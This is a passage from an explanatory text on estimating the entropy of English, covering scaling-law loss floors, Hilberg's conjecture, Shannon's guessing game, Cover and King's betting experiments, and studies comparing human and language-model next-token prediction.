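Even then, the 1.69 would describe only one mixture of text. About 45 per cent of the training text came from a large web collection and 30 per cent from books, and the rest was news, more web pages, code and a little Wikipedia. Kaplan's similar figure of 1.7 is weak support, because it comes from a different collection and tokenizer. At four to five characters per token, 1.69 nats per token is 0.49 to 0.61 bits per character. Llama 2 70B has already scored 0.527 on web pages, and Chinchilla scored 0.337 on code. The constant therefore cannot be a floor for every kind of text.

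The floor also depends on context length. Hoffmann's derivation defines the ideal predictor as one that sees text only up to a maximum length, so the floor includes uncertainty that earlier text would have resolved. For example, a chapter outside the window might have settled which name comes next. Source entropy, however, is defined as a limit with unlimited context.

The floor may also include patterns that transformers never learn. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* notes that adding a string of random tokens to every passage would raise every model's loss by the same constant amount. A perfectly regular pattern that no transformer could learn would have the same effect. Fitting a curve to the losses would not distinguish that pattern from real randomness, even though another kind of network might learn it.

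Finally, the constant depends on the assumed shape of the curve. While model losses remain well above the floor, a small error in that shape can move the constant above or below the source entropy. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the relation between computation and the best loss curved slightly, so fits to the smallest third of their runs gave different projections from fits to the largest third. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, advises treating a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem. Besiroglu and colleagues later re-analysed the Chinchilla data, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) uses both their constants and the originals.

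### How tuning affects the fit

A scaling law describes the best loss at each model size, so it also depends on how thoroughly researchers search for that loss. They search by trying different hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied the number of hyperparameter combinations they tried at each size. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on models with up to 268 million.

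| Combinations tried per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No scaling law visible |
| 16 | Still too noisy to estimate one |
| 64 | Law visible, but extrapolation weak |
| 256 | Accurate law |

Small models need so much tuning because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of randomly chosen combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. With too few trials, the small models' measured losses are higher than they would be with good settings. The size of this error differs between model sizes, which distorts the curve fitted through them.

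Kaplan's and Hoffmann's groups disagreed about how to divide computation between model size and text, and researchers have debated whether this is because they counted parameters differently. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* stresses that Kaplan's group left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary. Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting and got a reasonable scaling law from each. This suggests that whether a law appears depends less on how parameters are counted than on tuning, although the counting method could still change the recommended division.

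Even with good tuning, estimates of the floor were unreliable. When the researchers fitted the law to separate samples of 128 runs each, the curves agreed near the data but gave widely varying estimates of irreducible loss. This affected the choice between two transformer designs, which differ in where they place a layer that rescales the network's internal values. The fits predicted that the design that did worse in the tests would eventually overtake the other if each had its own floor, but not if they shared one. The researchers' models were far smaller than Hoffmann's, so the same spread need not apply to the 1.69. But they expect such estimates to be unreliable until the loss begins to level off, and at Gopher's scale Hoffmann's formula still puts the best model 0.24 nats above its floor.

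### Longer contexts

The other extrapolation gives a trained model more of the preceding text. Scheibner and colleagues did this with four transformers: OLMo 2 1B from the Allen Institute for AI, Llama 3.2 1B from Meta, Qwen3 8B from Alibaba, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model they trained themselves on far less data. They recorded the loss on the next token at each position in a string of text, averaged it over many strings, and then converted tokens to characters.

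The main comparison averaged results over 30,000 strings, each 4,096 tokens long and starting at a random point near the beginning of a web document. The researchers left out shorter documents, which prevents a change in the mix of documents from looking like an effect of context but limits the results to long documents. Their own model could process only 2,048 tokens, so its strings were half as long.

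At 100 characters of context, the losses were within Shannon's range for source entropy. They kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, with no plateau in any of the four models. Beyond 1,000 characters, the losses of three models agreed almost perfectly despite different tokenizers and training data, which suggests that the decline reflects the text more than the quirks of one model. The losses differed more below 100 characters, which is odd because spelling and grammar should be the easiest part to learn. The researchers suggest that training on long strings rewards good long-range prediction even if a model misses some short-range structure.

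Loss on English Wikipedia also continued to decline. Loss on poetry was higher and seemed to level off. The poetry sample was smaller, with 6,220 strings of 2,048 tokens, compared with more than 60,000 strings of 4,096 tokens for each of the other two. The plateau could be a property of poems, which are often short, so that one poem in a collection may help little in predicting the next. It could also arise because the models were trained on less poetry. The researchers leave open whether the differences between genres come from the texts or from the training data.

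About half of the decline came from a growing share of tokens becoming almost certain with more context. These presumably included the rest of a name that the text had already used several times. The other half came from the remaining tokens becoming somewhat easier to predict.

Scheibner's group saved versions of their own model during training. Its loss at short contexts soon came close to its final value, while its loss at long contexts kept falling slowly. The model thus learned long-range structure last, and might have learned more of it with longer training. Part of the apparent floor at long contexts may therefore be due to incomplete training.

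The researchers also looked for long-range structure without using a language model. They counted how often each pair of characters occurred a given distance apart and calculated the mutual information, the number of bits one character reveals about the other. Most of this information disappeared within 5 to 10 characters, but a small remainder persisted over thousands. In the web text, this remainder shrank roughly as distance to the power −0.12. In Wikipedia, it was smaller and fell more sharply after about 1,000 characters, which fits the slower decline in loss there.

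Characters thousands of positions apart may be correlated because both depend on the topic or the author's style, so these correlations do not show that one directly influences the other. If so, a model's loss would fall as it read further and identified the topic more precisely, then level off once the topic was clear. The loss had not leveled off in some collections, so Scheibner's group calculate that the uncertainty left after learning the topic would have to be below half a bit per character.

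### Hilberg's conjecture

The idea that there may be no plateau is older than language models. In 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg replotted Shannon's data on log-log axes. According to *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011), he saw about a dozen points on a fairly straight line and conjectured that the total entropy of a text of n characters grows in proportion to √n.

Under that rule, a text four times as long contains only twice as much information, so the average per character halves, and it approaches zero as the text gets longer. A next-character uncertainty of one bit after 100 characters would drop to 0.1 bits after 10,000. The losses that Scheibner and colleagues measured fell much more slowly than the short-context data would suggest. Since a loss is only an upper limit on the true uncertainty, their result doesn't rule out Hilberg's rate, but it doesn't support it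 either.

A weaker version has largely replaced the original, which *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) describes as too strong. It can be written as

H(n) ≈ h × n + c × n^β

where H(n) is the total entropy of n characters, β lies between 0 and 1, and h is the entropy per character that remains with unlimited context. Dividing by n gives h + c × n^(β−1). The second part shrinks towards zero, so the average approaches h. Hilberg's original version is the case where h is zero and β is about a half.

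*A Preadapted Universal Switch Distribution for Testing Hilberg's Conjecture* (2013) instead states the conjecture in terms of the information that two neighbouring blocks of text share, which should grow as a power of their length. For blocks of length n, this is 2H(n) − H(2n). The terms with h cancel, leaving c × (2 − 2^β) × n^β, so the shared information can grow without limit whether or not h is zero. The paper connects this growth with texts that refer repeatedly to a large body of knowledge, and with the new words that keep appearing in longer texts.

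It is very hard to tell from data whether h itself is zero. The next table compares two invented curves for the uncertainty of the next character. Both start at one bit after 100 characters and nearly meet again after 10,000. One has no floor and falls as n^−0.14. The other has a floor of 0.305 bits, and the part above the floor falls as n^−0.25.

| Characters of context | No floor (bits) | Floor of 0.305 (bits) |
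|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.14 | 0.33 |

Up to 10,000 characters, the curves differ by no more than about 0.03 bits, which is less than the error expected from an imperfect model. They separate clearly at around a million characters, the length of a long novel. *On Hilberg's Law and Its Links with Guiraud's Law* says it was unclear how anyone could verify even the general form of the law for real language.

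Most researchers suppose that h is positive, according to *Multiperiodic Processes* (2023). The paper also takes seriously the possibility that h is zero, and constructs random processes whose entropy per symbol falls to zero. These processes show only that zero entropy is mathematically possible. Some earlier evidence that h is zero came from how fast the longest repeated string grows with the length of a text. The paper notes that this growth implies a zero value only for Rényi entropy, a related measure, and not for the Shannon entropy that limits prediction.

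The entropy of text is very likely positive because, as Badger and Neligeorge point out, a writer has some freedom in how to complete most passages. If a writer chooses between two equally likely wordings just once in every 100 characters, and nothing earlier reveals the choice, the entropy cannot fall below 0.01 bits per character. Real writers seem very likely to have at least that much freedom. But the argument supports a small positive number just as well as 0.5, so it does little to locate the floor.

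No single figure can therefore be called "the entropy of English". Cover and King, quoted by Teahan and Cleary, wrote that English has many sources, each with its own entropy. An estimate is only meaningful for a given kind of text and length of context, and with unlimited context the entropy may be far below any loss that models have reached. Two predictors can still be compared without knowing the entropy. If they are tested on the same text with the same context, the source entropy is the same for both, so the difference between their losses equals the difference between their excess losses (the amounts by which they exceed that entropy).

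## How human prediction loss is estimated by guessing and betting

A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, so its loss can be calculated directly. Someone who has read "The cat slept on the" expects a place to sleep, but cannot list probabilities for the 27 possible next characters. Researchers have therefore inferred people's probabilities by having them guess letters in order or bet on them. Most of these researchers were trying to estimate the source entropy of English, so a human loss has to be derived from their figures.

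### Shannon's guessing game

Shannon's subject guessed the next letter of a passage, learned whether the guess was right, and continued until a guess was correct. Shannon recorded how many guesses each letter took. He took 100 random samples of fifteen letters from *Jefferson the Virginian*, which gave 100 trials for each context length from 0 to 14 letters, and ran another 100 trials with 100 letters of context. The subject could consult a dictionary, a list of common words and tables of letter frequencies. For contexts of zero and one letter, Shannon used the frequency tables instead of the subject's results.

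Let qᵢ be the share of letters found on guess number i. For an ideal guesser, Shannon proved that the entropy of the next letter, F, lies between two sums:

Σ i × (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) × log2 i ≤ F ≤ −Σ qᵢ × log2 qᵢ

Suppose a subject guesses 80 per cent of letters correctly on the first try, 10 per cent on the second, and 5 per cent each on the third and fourth.

| Guess | Share of letters | Contribution to lower bound | Contribution to upper bound |
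|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 2 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 4 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.02 |

The bounds are a factor of two apart, and more data would not bring them closer, because languages with different entropies can produce the same guess counts. In one language, every position might have a favourite letter with a probability of 80 per cent and three others with 10, 5 and 5 per cent, which gives an entropy of 1.02 bits. In another, 70 per cent of positions might allow only one letter, 10 per cent two equally likely letters, and 20 per cent four equally likely letters. The first guess would still be right 80 per cent of the time (70 + 5 + 5), and the later guesses would match too, but the entropy is only 0.50 bits. English lies somewhere in between, since the end of a word is usually much easier to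 guess than the beginning.

The upper bound holds for any guesser who would always make the same guesses after the same text, even if those guesses are poor. A predictor could achieve this bound, averaging exactly 1.02 bits, by copying the subject's ranking and always giving her first choice a probability of 0.80, her second 0.10, and so on.

The lower bound depends on the guesser ranking the letters correctly. If a text alternates A and B, and a subject who has not noticed picks between the two at random, she is right on her first guess half the time and on her second guess the other half. The formula then gives a lower bound of one bit, although the source entropy is zero. Real letter probabilities are not equal like those in the second language above, so the true entropy is well above the bound, and Shannon judged that in practice this margin more than made up for human mistakes. Moradi,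 Grzymala-Busse and Roberts (1998), in *Entropy of English text*, cite a later analysis by Maixner, which found that the bound would fail only for an exceptionally poor guesser and a very unusual kind of language. Even when the bound holds, it applies only to the context length used in the experiment, and the entropy with more context could be lower.

### One subject, 100 trials

Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits at 100 letters of context comes from testing one person, whom Moradi and colleagues identify as his wife. His results at shorter contexts give an idea of how noisy the estimate is.

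| Letters known | Lower bound (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.19 | 4.03 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.42 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 14 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

A sixth letter of context cannot make the next letter harder for an ideal predictor to guess, so the rise from 2.2 to 2.8 bits per character must be due to chance or a lapse by the subject. With 100 trials, a success rate of 80 per cent has a standard error of four percentage points.

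The upper bound is also sensitive to how rare events are treated. At 100 letters of context, 13 of the 100 letters took between 4 and 14 guesses, with only a few letters at each number of guesses. Shannon averaged these small counts in groups before applying the formulas. Mahoney, in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, got bounds of 0.65 and 1.24 from the raw counts, and 0.68 and 1.43 after smoothing them in a different way, a difference of about 0.2 bits in the upper bound.

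Other people did worse than Shannon's subject. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, list a 1968 repeat by Jamison and Jamison in which two subjects had upper bounds of 1.63 and 1.67 bits per character with 100 letters of context. Moradi and colleagues showed eight people 31 letters and asked them to guess the 32nd, using 100 passages from each of four books. On a signal processing textbook, the upper bound ranged from 1.62 for the best guesser to 2.28 for the worst. Everyone saw the same passages, so the spread reflects differences between the guessers and chance over 100 trials.

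Scores also depended on the text. Shannon said that newspapers, scientific writing and poetry generally gave somewhat poorer scores than ordinary literary prose. But in the experiment by Moradi and colleagues, the textbook had the lowest bound for seven of the eight people. The other texts were a novel, a children's book and a government aviation handbook. Technical prose is probably repetitive enough to be easy to predict once the reader knows the terms.

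Later experiments also cast doubt on Shannon's drop to 1.3 bits at 100 letters. Burton and Licklider tested readers on ten novels in 1955 and found no clear improvement beyond 32 letters of context. Moradi and colleagues tested readers on passages of 64 letters and found that the upper bound for a novel leveled off at about 2.05 bits after some 32 letters. Both experiments were small, so they could easily have missed a slow improvement.

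### Betting at 27 for 1

In *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English* (1978), Cover and King objected that the guessing bounds do not converge on the entropy, except for degenerate processes, so they had subjects bet instead. A subject starts with one unit of play money and divides it among the 27 symbols. The bet on the symbol that comes next pays 27 times its amount, and the other bets are lost. The subject then divides all of the resulting money in the same way for the next symbol.

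Suppose the bettor stakes a share on each letter of "chair" equal to that letter's probability in the first worked sum.

| Next letter | Share of capital on it | Capital is multiplied by | Capital afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1/8 | 3.375 | 3.375 |
| h | 1/4 | 6.75 | 22.8 |
| a | 1/2 | 13.5 | 307.5 |
| i | 0.95 | 25.65 | 7,889 |
| r | 0.95 | 25.65 | 202,342 |

After n letters the capital is S = 27ⁿ × b₁ × b₂ × … × bₙ, where bᵢ is the share staked on the letter that came up. Taking logarithms and dividing by n gives the estimate:

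log2 27 − (1/n) × log2 S = −(1/n) × Σ log2 bᵢ

In the example, log2 27 is 4.755, log2 of 202,342 is 17.63, and a fifth of that is 3.525. Subtracting 3.525 from 4.755 gives 1.23 bits per letter. This must match the loss in the first worked sum because the right-hand side is the definition of cross-entropy loss, with the bets as probabilities. The odds of 27 for 1 cancel out and only set the scale. A bettor who spreads the money evenly stays at one unit and scores 4.755 bits. A bettor who stakes everything on one wrong letter goes bankrupt, which corresponds to an infinite loss.

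Capital grows fastest in the long run if the bettor divides it according to the true probabilities. The estimate then converges on the source entropy as the text gets longer, provided that the text comes from a process with fixed statistics and a long sample is representative of it. With any other division, capital grows more slowly and the estimate ends up too high, just as the wrong probabilities for "gray" and "grey" raised the loss.

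Mahoney argues that bettors are usually too cautious, because people tend to overrate unlikely events, as buyers of insurance and lottery tickets do. If a letter has a true probability of 0.98 and a bettor stakes only 0.90 of the money on it, the loss exceeds the minimum by 0.074 bits on average, even if the rest of the money is divided correctly. This excess is small for one letter, but it recurs often because a large share of the letters in English are nearly certain.

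Ren and colleagues describe two experiments by Cover and King. In one, twelve subjects bet on 75 letters from *Jefferson the Virginian* and scored between 1.29 and 1.90 bits per letter. In the other, two subjects bet on 220 letters from a popular psychology book and scored 1.26 and 1.30. Mahoney gives a narrower range for individuals, 1.3 to 1.7.

Later sources give different values for the combined result. Teahan and Cleary give 1.25 on Shannon's text, Mahoney gives 1.3, and Tune (2013), in *Information Theory*, a set of lecture slides, gives 1.34 for the Jefferson book. Different ways of pooling may explain this. Suppose twelve bettors each manage a twelfth of a common fund. The fund cannot do better than its best bettor would have done with all the money, and it finishes with at least a twelfth of that amount, so its loss is higher than the best bettor's by at most log2(12)/75, or 0.05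 bits. With the best bettor at 1.29, the fund's loss would be between 1.29 and 1.34, which rules out 1.25.

A group that averages its bets before every letter can have a lower loss than any of its members. Suppose one bettor stakes 0.8 on one correct letter and 0.1 on the next, and another does the reverse. Each has an average loss of 1.82 bits per letter. Averaging their bets puts 0.45 on each correct letter, for a loss of 1.15 bits. A pooled score is therefore a poor measure of how well any one reader predicts.

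The weakness of these results is that they come from so little text. Seventy-five letters is about fourteen words, and a single letter that a bettor gave a one-in-a-thousand chance adds 0.13 bits to the average. Larger experiments are hard to run because setting 27 stakes for every letter is tedious. When Ren and colleagues tried the method online, most subjects gave up before finishing, so the researchers went back to the guessing method.

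### Narrowing the gap between the bounds

Part of the gap between Shannon's bounds comes from pooling easy and hard letters. In the 80/10/5/5 example, suppose that half of the letters are certain and the subject finds the other half in the proportions 60/20/10/10. Anyone who can tell the halves apart in advance can apply the formulas to each and average the results. The lower bound stays at 0.50, but the upper bound falls from 1.02 to 0.79. Levitin and Reingold (1994) also refined the guessing method to improve both bounds in *Entropy of Natural Languages*, where they aimed to estimate source entropy.

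Mahoney looked for where the entropy usually falls between the bounds. He had a compression program play Shannon's game. The program assigns probabilities to all 27 symbols, so he could rank them, count the guesses the program would have needed, and calculate both bounds. He also knew the program's actual loss from how far it compressed the text. In the last column below, 0 means that the loss equals the lower bound and 1 means that it equals the upper bound.

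| Test | Lower bound | Program's loss | Upper bound | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Far from the Madding Crowd*, first 10,000 characters | 2.01 | 3.03 | 3.13 | 0.907 |
| First 100,000 characters | 1.60 | 2.38 | 2.67 | 0.724 |
| All 731,361 characters | 1.42 | 2.06 | 2.45 | 0.625 |
| *Alice in Wonderland*, one character of context | 2.41 | 3.25 | 3.39 | 0.862 |
| Three characters of context | 1.47 | 2.16 | 2.50 | 0.674 |
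| Five characters of context | 1.30 | 1.97 | 2.32 | 0.660 |

The better the program predicted, the closer its loss came to the lower bound. Mahoney suggests that for a good predictor, some letters are nearly certain while others remain uncertain, as in the second of the two languages above. Because people also know words, grammar and facts, he assumed that their position was below 0.6. He concluded that the entropy of English was under 1.0 bit per character by Shannon's own bounds, or under 1.1 by the smoothed ones.

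His rounding is generous. A position of 0.6 between 0.6 and 1.3 bits gives 1.02 bits, and the same position between 0.68 and 1.43 gives 1.13. His assumption is plausible but goes beyond the data, since none of his tests gave a position below 0.625, and on *Alice* the position stopped falling after four characters of context (0.657, then 0.660 with five). The calculation also starts from the same 100 trials with one subject, and simulation cannot remove their sampling error.

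### A crowd of guessers

To get a larger sample, Ren and colleagues recruited 683 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small online tasks for pay. The participants played Shannon's game on 225 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, which averaged 151 characters and were in capital letters without punctuation. They made 172,954 predictions, including nearly 2,000 for each position up to the 70th character.

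This was enough data to test how small samples behave. The researchers drew 1,000 random subsets of a given size and computed an upper bound from each.

| Sessions per subset | Mean upper bound | Range without the top and bottom 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.340 | 1.124–1.467 |
| 500 | 1.405 | 1.349–1.455 |
| 1,000 | 1.412 | 1.383–1.438 |

Shannon had 100 trials at each context length. Estimates from subsets of that size ranged over a third of a bit. They were also about 0.07 bits too low on average, because a small sample misses many of the rare letters that take ten or twenty guesses. Shannon's estimate of 1.3 bits per character may have been too low for the same reason, although his smoothing partly offset this.

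With all sessions included, the lowest reliable upper bound was 1.407 bits per character, at the 70th character. To estimate the value for unlimited context, the researchers fitted a power law with a floor, the form discussed under Hilberg's conjecture, and got a floor of 1.39. A second curve gave 1.35. They set aside a third curve, which gave 1.57, higher than the bound already measured at 70 characters.

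The choice of sessions affected the estimate more than the choice of curve. Online workers may be careless or not fluent in English, so the researchers dropped every session that ended before the 70th character. From the rest, they kept the 1,000 sessions with the fewest guesses per character on average and repeated the extrapolation, which lowered the estimate to 1.22 bits per character.

This filter makes sense for estimating source entropy, because mistakes made out of boredom don't measure how predictable English is. But it selects sessions by score, and a session can score well for reasons other than effort. The sentence may have been easy, the guesses may have been lucky, or the worker may have looked the sentence up, which the researchers had no way to prevent.

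A Ukrainian replication shows how much the filter can matter. In *Entropy of Ukrainian*, Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) recruited 184 volunteers to guess sentences from five news articles, using an alphabet of 34 symbols. The volunteers saw the first 70 characters of each sentence before guessing, and some reported that they could find the full sentences online. The researchers removed 30 improbably good sessions, then calculated the upper bound after discarding various shares of the worst sessions.

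| Worst sessions discarded | Upper bound (bits per character) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.83 |
| 30 per cent | 1.58 |
| 50 per cent | 1.38 |
| 65 per cent | 1.20 |
| 80 per cent | 0.90 |
| 90 per cent | 0.33 |

The bound keeps falling as more sessions are discarded. If discarding had removed only careless work, the bound should have stopped falling once the careless sessions were gone. Lavreniuk and colleagues discarded 65 per cent of sessions, partly because unpaid volunteers are less committed than paid workers, and report 1.20 bits per character. This is very close to the 1.22 for English, but discarding half, roughly as Ren and colleagues did, would have given 1.38. The agreement between the two languages therefore depends a good deal on the cut-off.

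The lower bound of 0.599 for Ukrainian comes from the formula Σ qᵢ × log2 i, not Shannon's, so its closeness to his 0.6 does not confirm his figure. In the 80/10/5/5 example, this formula gives 0.28 and Shannon's gives 0.50. Shannon's formula would also have given a higher figure on the Ukrainian data.

Both online experiments also allowed only as many guesses in total as there were characters to guess, so weak guessers ran out before the end of a sentence. Ren and colleagues found that the share of correct first guesses rose to nearly 80 per cent by the 100th character. They took this as support for Shannon against the claim that context stops helping after 32 letters. Some of the rise must come from weaker guessers dropping out, but this matters less up to the 70th character, because over 85 per cent of subjects were still guessing.

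### Source entropy, average loss or best loss

| Result | Bits per character | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon, 100 letters of context | 0.6–1.3 | Source entropy at that context length |
| Cover and King, individuals | 1.26–1.90 | Each bettor's own loss |
| Cover and King, pooled | 1.25–1.34 | Loss of a group; upper estimate of source entropy |
| Mahoney | 1.1 or less | Meant as source entropy; closer to one good guesser's loss |
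| Ren and colleagues, all sessions | about 1.4 | Upper limit on average human loss, if people judged their odds well |
| Ren and colleagues, best 1,000 sessions | 1.22 | Upper limit on best human loss, on the same condition |

Mahoney's entry differs from his own description because the entropy he calculated for each novel was his program's loss on it, and a better program would have had a lower loss. His simulation therefore links the guess counts to the loss of whoever made the guesses. Applied to Shannon's counts, it estimates the loss Shannon's subject would have had if she had judged her own confidence as well as the program did, and the source entropy could be lower than that.

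The last two rows include a condition because guessing doesn't test confidence. A person who ranks the letters well might still bet on them badly. This wouldn't show up in the guess counts, so the person's loss could be higher than the estimate based on them. Pooling many people's counts can push the estimate too high instead. It treats strong and weak guessers alike, so the pooled upper bound is at least as high as the average of their separate upper bounds. Average human loss, calculated from probabilities as it is for models, could therefore be above or below 1.4.

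Cover and King's individual scores avoid both problems, and they are the only ones in the table that measure a person's loss directly. But they come from two short passages, and on the Jefferson passage the worst of the twelve bettors had a loss per letter almost 50% higher than the best.

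## How people and models compare on the same text

Most human estimates from guessing and betting are above 1.2 bits per character, while LLaMA 7B reached 0.84 on *Legends of Texas*. The people and the model were tested on different texts, which could account for part of the gap. A few researchers have given people and models the same passages.

### Seventy-five letters about Jefferson

Cover and King printed the passage that their twelve subjects bet on, so Ben Krause could later run a neural network on the same 75 letters. He used an LSTM, a design older than the transformer. An LSTM reads a text in order and carries a running summary forward. Krause had trained it on text8, the Wikipedia file. The passage comes from a 1948 biography, which differs from Wikipedia, so he also gave the network the earlier part of the book, which the human subjects had been free to consult. In one version,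 the network kept adjusting its parameters as it read.

| Predictor | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| Average subject | 1.59 |
| LSTM with fixed parameters | 1.44 |
| Twelve subjects, from their average winnings | 1.34 |
| LSTM that kept adjusting | 1.31 |
| Best subject | 1.29 |
| Twelve subjects combined into one predictor | 1.25 |

Later sources disagree about Cover and King's pooled result because the two figures in the table, 1.34 and 1.25 bits per character, come from different ways of combining the subjects.

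The subjects spent five hours each on average and used statistical aids. The better network still beat the average subject by 0.28 bits per character and came within 0.02 of the best subject. Over 75 letters, a gap of 0.02 bits per character is only 1.5 bits in total, which a predictor can lose by giving one letter about a third of the probability it should have. The result suggests that a good network of that period was about as good as a strong human bettor, but the sample is too small to rank them. A rerun with a current model would be hard to interpret because the passage is now online.

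### Guessing the next token

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues ran a much larger test on ordinary web text for *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022). The team, most of whom worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, revised the paper in 2024 after peer review.

In the first experiment, players on a website saw a passage from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and typed the token they thought most likely to come next. The site then revealed the true token and asked for the one after it. The 60 players were staff or advisers of the laboratory or members of a Facebook group, and earned $30 an hour. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29 per cent right. GPT-3 got 56 per cent right on the same dataset. GPT-Neo-125M, an open model with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, scored higher than every player.

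The researchers excluded 6.3 per cent of the questions because the answer was a line break or part of a character, which players could not enter. They also considered whether GPT-Neo and GPT-J, another open model, had trained on the test pages, since both trained on the Pile, which may overlap with OpenWebText. GPT-J's accuracy on the Pile was 57.9 per cent on training text and 58.0 per cent on held-out text, so memorisation probably did little to raise the models' accuracy.

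Unfamiliar tokens are a more serious problem. A player may correctly expect "that's" without knowing where the tokenizer splits it. The website rejected strings that were not tokens, which only partly solved the problem. When the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words, 62 per cent of the data, the gap between people and models shrank considerably, possibly because tokenization had held the players back. The filter also removed many rare names, which could have narrowed the gap too, since models have learned far more of those than people have. The researchers do not say how much each explanation contributes.

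Asking people to predict words instead of tokens avoids the problem. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022), Goldstein, Zada and colleagues transcribed a 30-minute podcast and divided it into six parts. For each part, a separate group of 50 people predicted every word. Participants saw at most the previous ten words, although those assigned a later part had first listened to the story up to that point. On average they predicted 28 per cent of words correctly, compared with 6 per cent for always guessing "the". GPT-2, with up to 1,024 tokens of context, predicted 36 per cent correctly.

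The 28 per cent is the average accuracy of individuals, although Shlegeris and colleagues describe it as the accuracy of an ensemble of 50 people. The crowd's most common guess was right on 36.8 per cent of words and GPT-2's first choice on 36.0 per cent. Both were right on 27.6 per cent of words, the crowd alone on 9.2 per cent and GPT-2 alone on 8.4 per cent. An early model thus practically tied with the vote of 50 people and clearly beat the average person, though it had the advantage of a longer written context.

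### From comparisons to a loss

Loss depends on confidence, which accuracy does not measure. To measure a person's loss directly, researchers would need the probability that person assigns to the true token, but asking about that token alone would give away the answer. Asking for probabilities for all 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would take far too long. In their second experiment, Shlegeris and colleagues instead asked participants for one probability ratio at a time.

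Each of the 54 participants read prompts of up to 120 tokens, each followed by two candidates for the next token. One was the true next token, and GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, had generated the other. The participant said how likely one of them was to be the true token, choosing from 11 answers: 1 per cent, 10 to 90 per cent in steps of ten, and 99 per cent.

Suppose the prompt is "The cat slept on the", the true next token is "chair", and only four tokens are possible. The probabilities below are invented.

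| Token | Player's probability | GPT-2's probability | Player's ratio to "chair" | Weighted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chair | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.00 |
| sofa | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| bed | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 3.00 |
| floor | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.00 |

The player's probabilities must add up to 1 and her ratios add up to 5, so her probability for "chair" must be 1/5. With 50,000 tokens the sum would need 50,000 questions, but most of it comes from the few most likely tokens, so the researchers used GPT-2 to choose which tokens to ask about. This is importance sampling, which more often draws the cases that are likely to matter and then corrects for the uneven sampling.

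The correction multiplies each ratio by GPT-2's probability for the true token and divides it by GPT-2's probability for the sampled one. For "sofa" this gives 2 × 0.4/0.3 = 2.67. GPT-2 draws "chair" 40 per cent of the time, "sofa" 30 per cent and so on, so over many draws the weighted ratios average 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2.67 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2. This is GPT-2's probability for "chair" divided by the player's, 0.4/0.2. The base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1, so the player's loss on this token is one bit higher than GPT-2's. For the whole test, the formula is

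human loss − GPT-2's loss ≈ average over prompts of log2[ (1/n) × Σ r(x) × g(y)/g(x) ]

where y is the true token, x is a sampled one, r(x) is how many times as likely as y the player thinks x is, g is GPT-2's probability, and n is the number of samples. Adding GPT-2's known loss gives the human loss, and raising 2 to that power gives the perplexity.

GPT-2 supplied the false tokens, so a player who thought it imitated web text perfectly would have no way to tell the real token from the generated one, and should answer 50 per cent every time. The researchers therefore weighted the score for each token by GPT-2's probability for it. With these weights, players do best by reporting their own odds between the two tokens, whatever they believe about GPT-2. In the example, the player should give "sofa" 67 per cent against "chair", and the closest permitted answer is 70.

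The participants made 1,640 comparisons on 120 prompts. Shlegeris and colleagues plot human perplexity without giving a number, but they describe the differences between people and models as much larger than 0.5 bits per token (about 0.1 bits per character). They conclude that people did worse than GPT-2 small. If so, GPT-3 had passed the human level by 2020, which is hard to reconcile with a human score of 0.7 bits per character.

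### How far to trust the estimate

One known bias makes people look better at prediction than they are. Suppose a player thinks "roof" is as likely as "chair", but GPT-2 gives "roof" a probability of one in a thousand. The weighted ratio for "roof" would be 400. With about ten samples per prompt, as in the human data, "roof" would be sampled for only about one prompt in a hundred, so most estimates would miss it and come out too low.

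The researchers tested the estimation method on models whose true loss they knew. With about 40 samples per prompt, the estimate was at most 0.5 bits per token too low. The human estimate used fewer samples, so its error could be larger. Correcting this error would raise the estimated human loss and widen GPT-2 small's lead over people.

The method assumes that everyone has the same probabilities, so disagreement between players raises the estimated human loss. If one player thinks "sofa" is nine times as likely as "chair" and another thinks the reverse, their ratios are 9 and 1/9. These average 4.6, as if the players together favoured "sofa", when they are evenly split.

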